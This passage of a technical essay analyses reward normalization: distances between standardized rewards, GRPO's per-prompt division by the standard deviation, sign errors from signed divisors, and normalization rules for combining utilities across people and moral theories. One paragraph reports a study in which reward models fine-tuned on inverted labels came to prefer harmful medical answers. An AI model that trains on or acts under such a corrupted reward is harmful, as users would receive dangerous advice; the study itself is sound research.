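The true distance is 0. The estimated L2 distance is about 0.14 if the reward is ten times the size of the error, 0.45 if it is three times the size, and 1 if the two are the same size. By this formula, the distance of 0.90 between equivalent rewards in the Reacher test corresponds to errors about four fifths the size of the reward. If one averaged standardized rewards, the same magnification would give an almost indifferent party full weight.

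A common repair is to add a small constant $\delta$ to the denominator. This makes the standardized reward continuous at zero, so by the proof above it can't be scale-invariant. With $\delta = 0.01$, the standardized version of $T$ still has length close to 1, but that of $0.001T$ has length 0.37. These two standardized rewards are now 0.63 apart, even though $T$ and $0.001T$ rank policies identically. The standardized versions of $0.001T$ and its negative are only 0.74 apart instead of 2. The repair is safe only if rewards as small as $\delta$ don't matter, and whether a reward is that small depends on the units.

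One can instead set a threshold and treat any canonical reward below it as zero. A fixed threshold also depends on the reward's units. Making it a fraction of the raw reward's size is worse, because shaping changes that size and the threshold may erase an exact preference, such as the one for the fourth action in (1000, 1000, 1000, 1001). A threshold set at a multiple of the estimated error avoids both problems, because the error scales with the reward. Measuring the error requires repeating the whole estimate, including retraining any network that approximates the value function, and repetition doesn't reveal errors that are the same every time. The normalization also still has a jump, at the threshold instead of at zero.

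Reporting the undivided size next to the distance takes almost no extra work and doesn't change the distance. The size is in arbitrary units, but comparing it with its estimated error shows whether a distance of 1.4 reflects disagreement or noise. This seems the best default, with a threshold based on the error where a program has to decide automatically.

### A separate scale for every prompt

Nearly constant rewards are routine in one current use of standardization. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, trains language models on problems with checkable answers. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and a checker usually gives 1 to correct ones and 0 to the rest. Each answer then gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

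$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. For a single prompt, this is the one-state problem again: center the reward, then divide by its L2 size.

With 0/1 rewards and a pass rate of $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At a 2% pass rate it is 0.14, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.98/0.14 = 7 and a wrong one has −0.14. An advantage of 7 requires a group of at least 50 answers, because a single correct answer among $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is only 2.65 in a group of 8. At 0% or 100%, every answer has the same reward, so the standard deviation is 0. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then all 0, and the group is useless for training.

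Often, every answer in a group receives the same reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used one language model's recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate how often this would happen. The estimate was 44% for groups of 8 and still 17% for groups of 64. The DAPO method discards such groups and samples others in their place.

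Losing the unanimous groups also biases the advantages in the remaining groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it, and that correct answers to very easy prompts get too much credit. At a pass rate of 99%, a correct answer should get an advantage of 0.10. But a group of 8 contributes only if it contains a wrong answer, and with seven right and one wrong, each correct answer gets 0.38.

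The larger dispute is whether to scale each prompt's reward separately at all. A single scale for the whole reward leaves the ordering of policies unchanged, but per-prompt scales multiply the reward by different numbers for different prompts, and these numbers change as the model learns. Bay and Yearick, building on earlier work, show that when groups are large, training without per-prompt division performs gradient ascent on the average pass rate $p$, while training with it does so on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small improvement counts 7.1 times its size at a pass rate of 2%, but only twice its size at 50%.

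This can reverse the preference between two changes to the model. Suppose one would raise a prompt's pass rate from 2% to 3%, and the other would raise a different prompt's pass rate from 50% to 52%. The second change adds more to the average pass rate, but it adds only 0.040 to the arcsine objective, compared with 0.064 for the first.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) made the main case against dividing by the standard deviation. It calls the effect a question-level difficulty bias, notes that normalization in reinforcement learning usually covers a whole batch, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the mean. Dr. GRPO also drops a division by answer length. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Removing the length division alone could explain that, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of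 dividing by the standard deviation.

Contested prompts get a larger total update than nearly decided ones with or without the division, though the division reduces the ratio between the two. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore overstates the objection when it says that the formula gives the most weight to prompts that are almost decided and very little to contested ones. That is true of the weight per unit of improvement, but not of the total update. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, give the sum of the absolute advantages in a group as $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a group of 8, this is 8 if the answers split evenly and 5.3 if they split seven to one. Without the division, the sums are 4 and 1.75. On the mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that with very large groups the division raises the share of the total update going to prompts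 below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of 8, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

The argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it can speed up training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang et al., 2026) proves for a simplified model that a prompt's objective curves less when its reward varies less. Training can then safely take longer steps on that prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens them. The paper also proves a better convergence bound with division than without it if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, stays below 0.4 (its maximum is 0.5). The proof assumes that updates for different prompts do not interfere. In a real training run, they hardly interfered at first but did so more as training went on.

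Ge and colleagues also compared using a separate scale for each prompt, one scale per batch and no scale. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, per-prompt scales did best. Their lead over no scale reached about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the final differences between the three methods were within the variation between runs. Per-prompt scales led again when that model trained on harder problems, but that result comes from a single run.

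Other evidence is similarly modest. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so improving on one prompt never hurt another, which is when uneven weights do the least harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps. Without the divisions by length and standard deviation, it reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO, about the difference expected between runs. Liu and colleagues offer indirect support for the division. In a related method with no built-in dependence on difficulty, weighting prompts by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as GRPO in effect does, worked better than weighting them by $p(1-p)$.

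Another weakness of such comparisons is that dropping the division can act like a lower learning rate, because it shrinks the advantages. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when one answer in the group differs from the rest, the advantages shrink almost threefold in a group of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Optimizers that rescale their own steps compensate for this only when the factor is the same for all prompts.

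Graded rewards bring back the noise problem. In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the gap between the rewards, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.999. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with two answers, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference. In larger groups that earn a bonus for diverse answers, dividing by the standard deviation changed the mix of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the predicted mix. The paper uses advantages without this division throughout.

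*Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* pools prompts of similar difficulty and divides each pool by a shared standard deviation, a compromise between one scale for all prompts and a separate scale for each. A nearly unanimous group therefore no longer sets its own scale. The paper reports gains on several benchmarks that combine images and text. Sharing a scale makes the divisor steadier, but different pools still get different weights, so the ordering of policies can still change.

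## Rewards multiplied by a negative number

Scale normalization can safely discard a positive factor because multiplying a reward by one doesn't change how it orders policies. Multiplying by −1 turns every expected return $J(\pi)$ into $-J(\pi)$, so the best policy becomes the worst and every strict preference reverses. Only trivial rewards, which give every policy the same expected return, order policies the same way as their negations. A normalization that discards the sign therefore assigns the same representative to rewards that order policies in opposite ways.

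A norm keeps the sign. The rule $n(kv) = |k|\,n(v)$ gives $n(-v) = n(v)$, and canonicalization is linear, so for any non-trivial reward

$$s(-R) = \frac{-c(R)}{n(-c(R))} = -s(R).$$

If the same norm also measures the distance, opposite rewards are $n(2s(R)) = 2$ apart, the maximum for two rewards of size 1, with the zero reward midway between them. EPIC halves this to 1. (The noisy Reacher estimate was 1.706.)

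If the L2 norm is used both to normalize rewards and to measure the distance between them, only opposite rewards are at the maximum distance of 2. If the L1 norm is used for both, other pairs can also reach the maximum. For example, after normalization, $T = (4, 1, -1, -4)$ is 2 away from both $-T$ and $-F = (-1, -1, 1, 1)$, because every entry of $T$ has the opposite sign to the matching entry of $-F$. Using different norms for the two steps can be worse, because the opposite of a reward may not be the reward farthest from it. When rewards are divided by their largest absolute value and compared by L2 distance, $T$ is 2.92 away from $-T$ but 3.34 away from $-F$.

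Fine-tuning can change both the sign and the scale of a reward. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers, on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions with the harmful answer labeled as better. They tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight areas of advice. Before this training, one model scored harmful answers 37.1 points lower than sound ones on average and never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards, it scored them 2.6 points higher and preferred them in 88% of pairs. Control training, on pairs of sound answers with the politer one labeled as better, shrank the gap almost as much but did not change its sign. Harmful answers still scored 3.0 points lower, and the model preferred them in only 9.5% of pairs.

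The inverted model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 83.8 to 78.5. A reversal on one kind of question can thus have little effect on an average over many kinds. A reward distance can miss errors in the same way, as EPIC did with Mirage.

### What negation does to a correlation

Negating a reward changes its correlation with any other reward from $\rho$ to $-\rho$. If $X$ and $Y$ are the values of two canonical rewards on a random transition, the Pearson distances are

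$$D(X,Y)^2 = \frac{1-\rho}{2}, \qquad D(-X,Y)^2 = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

The squares of $Y$'s distances from $X$ and $-X$ add up to 1. For example, when $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.8, $Y$ is 0.316 from $X$ and 0.949 from $-X$. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because standardized rewards lie on a sphere with $X$ and $-X$ at the ends of a diameter, and the lines from any third point on the sphere to those two ends meet at a right angle. Other norms do not have this property. With L1 in both steps and the result halved, $T$ is 0.3 from $F$ and 1 from $-F$, so the squares add up to 1.09.

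Gleave and colleagues prove that $D(aX+c,\, bY+d) = D(X,Y)$ for any constants $c$ and $d$ and any positive $a$ and $b$. Nyanhongo and colleagues credit them with the same equation for all real $a$ and $b$, but it is guaranteed only when $a$ and $b$ are nonzero and have the same sign. If both are negative, the two reversals cancel. If $Y = X$, $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The same paragraph of the Nyanhongo paper correctly gives a distance of 1 for a correlation of −1. If $a$ or $b$ is zero, the scaled variable becomes a constant, and its correlation with anything is undefined. The error doesn't affect SRRD, the distance Nyanhongo and colleagues propose, because it uses the ordinary Pearson formula.

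Skalse and colleagues overlook negative constants in two places. In a footnote, they say that $R$ and $cR$ order policies the same way for an arbitrary constant $c$, although their formal result requires $c$ to be positive. In their proof that the value range is a norm, they write $n(\alpha R) = \alpha\, n(R)$ for all numbers $\alpha$, which would give some rewards a negative norm, so the factor should be $|\alpha|$ instead of $\alpha$.

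### Divisors that can be negative

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a bug that flipped the sign of the reward during training. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language. The model therefore learned to write fluent text with the most negative sentiment it could produce.

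Normalization can cause the same reversal if the divisor is a signed quantity. Suppose the divisor $g$ is linear, so that $g(-R) = -g(R)$. Then

$$\frac{-R}{g(-R)} = \frac{R}{g(R)},$$

and a reward and its negation come out identical. One of the two has been turned upside down. Several natural-looking divisors have this defect.

- **The sum of the weights.** Many rewards are weighted sums of features, and it is tempting to make the weights add up to 1. The weights (3, −1, −1) and (−3, 1, 1) have sums of 1 and −1, so both become (3, −1, −1). Sums near zero are unstable as well. The weights (1, −0.99) become (100, −99), while (1, −1.01) become (−100, 101).
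- **The reward of a reference transition.** Dividing $T$ by the reward of its first action gives (1, 0.25, −0.25, −1). Dividing $-T$ by the reward of its first action gives the same list.
- **The return of a reference policy.** If every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal, all returns are negative, and dividing by any of them makes delay look good. Shaping can also decide the sign. In the one-state problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, the uniformly random policy earns 30 under (7, 4, 2, −1) and −10 under the equivalent reward (3, 0, −2, −5). Dividing each reward by its own return gives two rewards with opposite orderings.

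Dividing by the absolute value of a reference transition's canonical reward preserves the reward's sign, but the divisor can be zero even when the reward as a whole isn't trivial. Another option is to divide by the expert's return minus a random policy's return. Shaping cancels in this difference, but the result can still be negative. If a fitted reward ranks the random policy above the expert, the division reverses that ranking and hides a serious error in the fit.

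Attainable utility preservation discourages side effects by penalizing an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards, compared with a baseline action such as doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards have arbitrary units, so the method divides the penalty by a scale. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one choice of scale, the sum of the best achievable returns after the baseline action, and requires the rewards to be strictly positive. Without that condition, the penalty can become a bonus. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, whose best achievable return is −10 after doing nothing and −15 after some action. The change is 5 and the divisor is −10, so the scaled penalty is −0.5, and subtracting it increases the agent's reward for causing the side effect.

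The review *Low impact agency* (2023) uses absolute values in the divisor, which makes the penalty 0.5. Adding a constant to an auxiliary reward still changes this divisor, although the constant affects no preferences. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) requires a positive scale in its theoretical results and shows how to avoid the problem with constants. If the divisor is itself a penalty, meaning a sum of absolute changes in achievable return, constants cancel, as do positive factors common to all the auxiliary rewards.

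### Distances that ignore the sign

Comparing absolute correlations discards the sign in the distance step instead of the divisor. Replacing $\rho$ with $|\rho|$ in EPIC's formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-|\rho|}{2}} = \min\big(D(X,Y),\, D(-X,Y)\big).$$

This distance depends on the angle between the lines through the two rewards, not on which way each reward points along its line. It is 0 for opposite rewards, reaches its maximum of 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and still obeys the triangle inequality. It measures whether two rewards depend on the same features in the same proportions, regardless of whether those features raise or lower each reward.

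Treating a reward and its negative as equivalent is sometimes useful. The two players in a zero-sum game have opposite rewards, so EPIC puts those rewards at distance 1, farther from each other than from an unrelated reward. Someone sorting fitted rewards by the game they came from would want to group these two together. A correlation of −0.95 with the true reward is also a useful warning, because a method that finds the right features but inverts them probably has a sign error. Reporting the signed correlation serves both purposes, so there is little reason to publish only its absolute value.

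Ignoring the sign is harmful for other kinds of sorting. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering reward models trained with different techniques or data and trusting the larger clusters more. A distance that ignores sign would put an inverted model in the same cluster as the correct ones.

A sign-blind distance also cannot bound regret. A non-trivial reward and its negation have a worst-case regret of 1, but the sign-blind distance between them is 0. No constant $U$ makes $U \cdot 0$ as large as 1, so the distance is not sound.

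Adding a constant to the bound would not make it useful, because the constant would have to equal the whole value range, which no loss can exceed anyway.

A weaker guarantee still holds. Let $d$ be the smaller of the distances from $R_1$ to $R_2$ and from $R_1$ to $-R_2$, measured with a sound distance. Then either $R_2$ or $-R_2$ has a worst-case regret of at most $U \cdot d$ under $R_1$, though $d$ alone doesn't determine which. One trusted comparison of two policies can identify which one does if their true returns differ by more than $U \cdot d$ as a fraction of the value range, because the reward that satisfies the bound must then rank them correctly.

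Gleave and colleagues tested another distance, NPEC, that loses only part of the information about sign. It takes the smallest distance from $R_B$ to any reward equivalent to $R_A$, then divides it by the corresponding distance for the zero reward. In the one-state problem with L2 and equal weights, the result is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ for positive correlations. For negative correlations, positive multiples of $R_A$ get closer to $R_B$ as the multiplier approaches zero, so the result is always 1. NPEC therefore distinguishes a good reward from an inverted one, but gives an inverted reward the same score as an unrelated one or a constant.

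### Normalizers that treat a reward and its negation differently

A divisor can be positive for every non-trivial reward and still give $R$ and $-R$ different sizes. For example, the largest entry minus the mean is 3 for $S = (3, -1, -1, -1)$ but 1 for $-S = (-3, 1, 1, 1)$. Dividing gives (1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−3, 1, 1, 1), so the negation ends up three times as large. The mean minus the smallest entry has the reverse effect.

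In the one-state problem, maximum minus mean meets every condition for a norm except the one about negative factors. Positive factors still cancel, and the sign is preserved. The soundness proof also holds, because maximum minus mean is never more than maximum minus minimum. But the distances it gives are a problem. With L2 as the distance step, $T$ is 2.92 from $-T$, while $S$ is 4.62 from $-S$. Negating both rewards also changes the distance between them, from 0.89 for $T$ and $S$ to 2.47 for $-T$ and $-S$. If one person entered the data as rewards and another entered the same data as costs, they would report very different distances.

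Stuart Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, proposes a condition that rules this out. The setting is an agent unsure which of several utility functions is its own. A normalization $h$ picks one utility function from each class $[u]$ of equivalent ones, and utility reflection requires

$$h[u] = -h[-u].$$

Negating a reward negates its standardized form, $s(-R) = -s(R)$, exactly when $n(-v) = n(v)$ for every canonical reward $v$. The L1 norm, the L2 norm, the largest absolute value and the value range all satisfy this condition, as does any norm.

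Armstrong lists the condition as an axiom without arguing for it. It doesn't follow from the weaker idea that the labels of the options shouldn't matter. In another post, Armstrong considers two utility functions that turn into each other when the options are relabeled, and notes that every normalization under discussion treats them alike. Reversing the order of the four actions turns $T$ into $-T$, so even maximum minus mean gives those two the same size. No relabeling turns $S$ into $-S$, so reflection is an additional requirement for that pair.

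The argument for it comes from moral philosophy. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask how to weigh moral theories for someone who is unsure which is true, and want theories held with equal confidence to have equal influence. They compare a theory on which most options are nearly as good as possible and a few are terrible with its exact inversion, on which most options are poor and a few are superb. They argue that inverting a theory should reverse the signs of the differences between options but leave their magnitudes the same. Maximum minus mean favors the theory with a few terrible options, and mean minus minimum favors the one with a few superb options, so they reject both rules. They see no reason to treat unlikely, extremely good outcomes differently from unlikely, extremely bad ones, but would reconsider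 if someone gave one.

Maximum minus mean, however, measures what an agent choosing at random would gain per step by learning the reward and optimizing it. Under $S$ that gain is 3, because only one of the four actions is good. Under $-S$ it is 1, because three of the four are tied for best. The value range is 40 for both, so it does not capture this difference. If the divisor is meant to measure the gain from optimization, reflection is the wrong requirement. It does seem appropriate for measuring distance, since the distance between two reward functions should not depend on whether someone records them as rewards or costs.

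## Averaging normalized rewards

Someone who has to pick one policy for two users, or who is unsure which of two rewards is right, can standardize both rewards and maximize their average. The choice of scale normalizer matters more here than in a distance, where it never affects which rewards count as equivalent. The normalizer sets each reward's weight in the average, so changing it can change which policy is best.

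If the two rewards have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the sum is

$$w_1\,\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))} + w_2\,\frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}.$$

Canonicalization changes rewards only by shaping and redistribution, so it affects the ordering of policies under this sum only through the two divisors. For given weights, the ordering depends on the divisors only through their ratio.

In the one-state problem, let one user's canonical reward be $S = (3, -1, -1, -1)$ and the other's be $G = (-1, -1, 1, 1)$. The first user wants the first action, and the second user wants the third or fourth. With equal weights, the sums are as follows. The value ranges omit the common factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

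| Divisor | Sizes of S and G | Sum after division | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 6, 4 | (0.25, −0.42, 0.08, 0.08) | First |
| L2 | 3.46, 2 | (0.37, −0.79, 0.21, 0.21) | First |
| Largest absolute value | 3, 1 | (0, −1.33, 0.67, 0.67) | Third and fourth |
| Value range | 4, 2 | (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | First, third and fourth |

The first action scores 4 more than the third under $S$ and 2 less under $G$. With equal weights, it therefore beats the third if the size of $S$ is less than twice the size of $G$. The ratio of these sizes is 1.5 for L1, 1.73 for L2, exactly 2 for the value range and 3 for the largest absolute value. With unequal weights, the first action beats the third only if $S$ has more than 43% of the total weight under L1, 46% under L2, 50% under the value range and 60% under the largest absolute value.

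Any error in the divisor used to normalize a user's reward changes that user's influence on the average. If the divisor is a maximum estimated from samples that miss a rare peak, it can be ten times too small, and that user then counts ten times as much as they should.

### Utilities across people and moral theories

Economists and philosophers have argued about the same choice for decades. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of consistency conditions, then some utility function $U$ represents them, and so does $aU + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. When utilities are summed across people, the shift $b$ only adds a constant, but the scale $a$ changes the person's weight in the sum. Philosophers face this problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weight each theory's verdicts by the probability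 they give it.

Averaging without normalizing the scales can let a theory with very little credence dominate the result. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has the rest of their credence in a view on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If both views put the same value on a life, the second determines the answer to nearly every question about lying. To prevent this, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord want equally credible theories to have equal influence, which they call equal say.

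One objection is that fairness is owed to people, not to theories, and that if a theory really has higher stakes, its numbers should be larger. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories truly compare. They think equal say is still useful if there is no fact about how theories compare, or if there is one but acting on it would let extreme theories dominate.

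### Range normalization

The oldest proposal rescales each party's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. For rewards, it amounts to dividing by the value range, which is a norm on canonical rewards.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this averaging rule as the only one that satisfies a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences. The condition it weakens most is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the social choice between two options may depend only on how people rank those two. The paper argues that the full condition must be given up because information about how strongly someone prefers one option to another has to come from comparisons with further options. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) derives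 the same rule from three conditions on how a planner trades one person's chance of their best option against another's.

The derivation in Karni and Weymark (2024), *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, makes it easiest to see what the rule assumes.

1. For any lottery, find the probability $q$ such that the person is indifferent between the lottery and a gamble that gives their best outcome with probability $q$ and their worst otherwise. The strength of their preference between two lotteries is the difference between the two values of $q$.
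2. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, if individuals and society all satisfy the axioms for gambles and society respects unanimous preferences, then society maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. (The individuals' preferences must also be able to vary independently.)
3. Suppose two people disagree about two lotteries with equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Impartiality requires society to be indifferent too.
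4. The weighted gain of one then equals the weighted loss of the other, so their weights are equal.

The tie between $S$ and $G$ is a case of step 3, since moving from the third action to the first takes one user from worst to best and the other from best to worst. But steps 2 to 4 would equalize the weights on whatever scale step 1 used, so if step 1 measured strength in standard deviations, the result would be variance normalization. Karni and Weymark accept that their measure is a normative choice, and that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ.

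The main objection to range normalization is that it ignores everything between the extremes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarianism bounded above at ten billion happy lives and below at ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolute ban on certain acts, including lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. Range normalization makes lying as bad under the ban as falling from the upper bound to the lower is under utilitarianism. If the family has five members, saving them is worth about five twenty-billionths of the distance between the bounds, so the expected loss from lying is about 40 million times the expected gain.

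The earlier concentrated and flat rewards over 1,000 actions have the same shapes as Sophie's two theories. Both rewards run from −1 to 1, so range normalization leaves them unchanged. Dividing by the L2 norm would scale up the concentrated reward 22-fold relative to the flat one.

Armstrong raises a different worry in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*: it isn't clear why the worst outcome should matter to an agent that will never aim for it, and counting it may invite extortion. A commenter would rather give a dollar the same value under every theory, so that remote extremes have no effect. Armstrong replies that the range compares the expected results of policies the agent could follow, which are less remote than the best and worst conceivable outcomes. The commenter later found a flaw in the dollar rule. If money has diminishing value under a theory, then the less money the theory receives,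 the more another dollar is worth under it. Scaling that dollar to the same value as under other theories lowers the theory's weight, so it receives even less, and with logarithmic utility it ends up with nothing.

### Variance normalization

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to give every theory the same variance across options, and they offer two arguments for it.

The first measures a theory's influence by the distance from its utility function to the nearest constant function, which rates all options equally and so cannot affect any decision. With Euclidean distance, the nearest constant is the mean, and the distance is the standard deviation times a factor that depends only on the number of options. With L1 distance, the nearest constant is the median, and the rule equalizes the mean absolute deviation from it. With the maximum norm, the nearest constant is the midpoint between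 the highest and lowest utilities, and the distance is half the range.

This approach uses the same three entrywise norms, but with the best offset removed from each function separately. That changes two of the results for $S$ and $G$. Subtracting 1 from every entry of $S$ lowers its largest absolute value from 3 to 2, while that of $G$ is already at its minimum of 1. The ratio becomes 2, and the third and fourth actions no longer beat the first. Under L1, adding 1 to every entry of $S$ lowers its size from 6 to 4, which makes the ratio 1 and increases the first action's lead. The L2 result doesn't change, because both rewards already have mean zero. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right one, so this argument narrows the options but doesn't settle the choice.

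Their second argument uses voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. They assume nobody knows how the rest of the credence is spread, and add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of credence in a theory with utility function $U$.

1. The sliver can reverse the choice between options $A$ and $B$ only if they were nearly tied, to within about $\varepsilon\,|U(A)-U(B)|$.
2. The chance of such a near-tie is proportional to $|U(A)-U(B)|$. Giving every theory the same chance of being decisive therefore means equalizing the average gap between two options, which is the mean-difference rule.
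3. A reversal also matters more when the gap is large. Multiplying the chance by the gap gives $(U(A)-U(B))^2$, and the average of this over two independently drawn options is twice the variance.

They find step 3 the more natural measure of influence. Variance is the only rule that both arguments can support. The proof assumes that no option is special in advance and that options appear independently of one another.

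Variance normalization may also discourage lying, at least when people report their own utilities. Abram Demski's *Comparing utilities* explains that range normalization rewards exaggeration. A person can report 1 for every option above some threshold and 0 for the rest, which gives their preferences as much weight as the scale allows. Under variance normalization, this exaggeration raises the variance of the report, so the report is scaled down. This works only if everyone has the same beliefs about which outcomes are likely. Demski relays a warning from the voting theorist Jameson Quinn that this is far from true in practice and that the incentives are then particularly bad. Range normalization at worst turns into approval voting, which works fairly well, and Demski came to think that range normalization was probably better in practice.

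### Maximum minus mean, and the mean difference

Armstrong prefers the maximum minus the mean, the gap between the best policy and a random one, because the purpose of an agent with a single utility function is to close that gap. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (Armstrong, 2019) interprets most of the rules as what a party would pay for a change of control. The range is what the party would pay to take over from an enemy who minimizes its utility, and the maximum minus the mean is what it would pay to take over from chance. The mean difference is the average amount it would pay to swap the worse of two randomly drawn outcomes for the better. Variance has no such interpretation because it depends on squared utilities.

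In the one-state problem with four equally likely actions, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Corresponding size of a canonical reward | S | G | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Value range | 4 | 2 | First, third and fourth |
| Variance | L2 norm weighted by the options' probabilities | 1.73 | 1 | First |
| Maximum minus mean | Not a norm | 3 | 1 | Third and fourth |
| Mean difference | A norm, but not one of the entrywise ones | 2 | 1.33 | First |

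The main objection to maximum minus mean is that it fails the reflection condition and so is not a norm. Defenders can answer that the asymmetry is deliberate, since a random policy is a realistic fallback and the worst policy isn't. Still, it gives a low weight per unit to anyone who is hard to please, such as the first user. The mean difference satisfies reflection, but the objection to it is that it measures how often a theory would be decisive without accounting for how much is at stake in those cases.

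In an environment with more than one state, the options are policies, so the variance is that of $J(\pi)$ across policies. This is a quadratic function of the reward, like a squared L2 norm, but its weights come from how much visit counts vary between policies and include terms that link pairs of transitions. Weighting by transition probabilities therefore gives a different quantity. In the two-state environment, $C$ and $D$ have equal L2 norms, but the standard deviations of their returns across deterministic policies differ by a factor of about 1,100, as do their value ranges.

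*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) uses a third version of variance normalization. It takes the variance across actions of each theory's $Q$, the expected return from taking an action and then following the current compromise policy, and averages it over the states the agent visits. For $C$ and $D$ this gives a ratio of about 32, because the standard deviation is the square root of an average in which the rare state has a weight of one in a thousand. A party that cares only about the rare state would fare very differently under each of the three versions.

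Ecoffet and Lehman tested variance normalization on small simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. They compared it with a scheme that gives each theory an equal budget of votes to allocate freely. In one version, the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley onto two people, or push a large man in front of it. With the vote budgets, the agent took the first choice of whichever theory had slightly more credence. With variance normalization, it took the compromise option of diverting the trolley when the two credences were similar.

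### Which options count

All of these rules depend on the list of options, but in different ways. Suppose someone lists the first action three times, as three buttons that do the same thing. This leaves the range unchanged but affects the other rules. The standard deviations of $S$ and $G$ become 2 and 0.94, so their ratio rises to 2.12 and the third and fourth actions now win under variance normalization. The mean-difference rule switches the same way. Maximum minus mean switches from the third and fourth actions to the first, because the sizes become 2 and 1.33.

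The usual reply is to assign probabilities to options instead of counting them, so that three identical buttons together get the same probability as one button would. Someone has to supply those probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the decision-maker's fundamental prior, which is what the decision-maker would believe before seeing any evidence. This keeps the scale from changing as the decision-maker learns. Two people with different priors would still weigh the same theories differently.

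Armstrong's second complaint about variance and the mean difference is that irrelevant information changes them. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and one theory has all its stakes in the first while another has all its stakes in the second. Now suppose that in the second situation the agent also notices the color of some ink, which is irrelevant to both theories. Policies can now respond to each color separately, so a random policy's return in that situation averages two independent choices instead of one. If the colors are equally likely, the second theory's standard deviation falls by a factor of 1.41 and its weight rises by 41%. The maximum, minimum and mean stay the same. Averaging the variance over situations, as Ecoffet and Lehman do, avoids this, because splitting a situation into two identical halves leaves the average unchanged.

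Normalizing by the range is no safer when someone adds an extreme option. Ecoffet and Lehman gave their agent a "doomsday" action that both theories rated worst. The agent never chose it, but its presence often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. In a single decision with ten people on the track, the utilitarian values are −1 for diverting, −10 for doing nothing and −300 for doomsday, and the deontological values are −1, 0 and −10. Without doomsday, the agent diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has more than 50% of the credence. Adding doomsday raises that threshold to 76% or 77% under all four rules. Deleting options that every theory rejects would work here, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend that to harder cases.

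A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests drawing options by picking a theory at random and taking the option it ranks highest. Doomsday then has probability zero. With equal weights, the draw for $S$ and $G$ is the first action half the time and the third or fourth otherwise. All four rules then give a ratio of 2 and a tie. The drawback is that in a single decision between two parties, the one with more weight wins regardless of the stakes.

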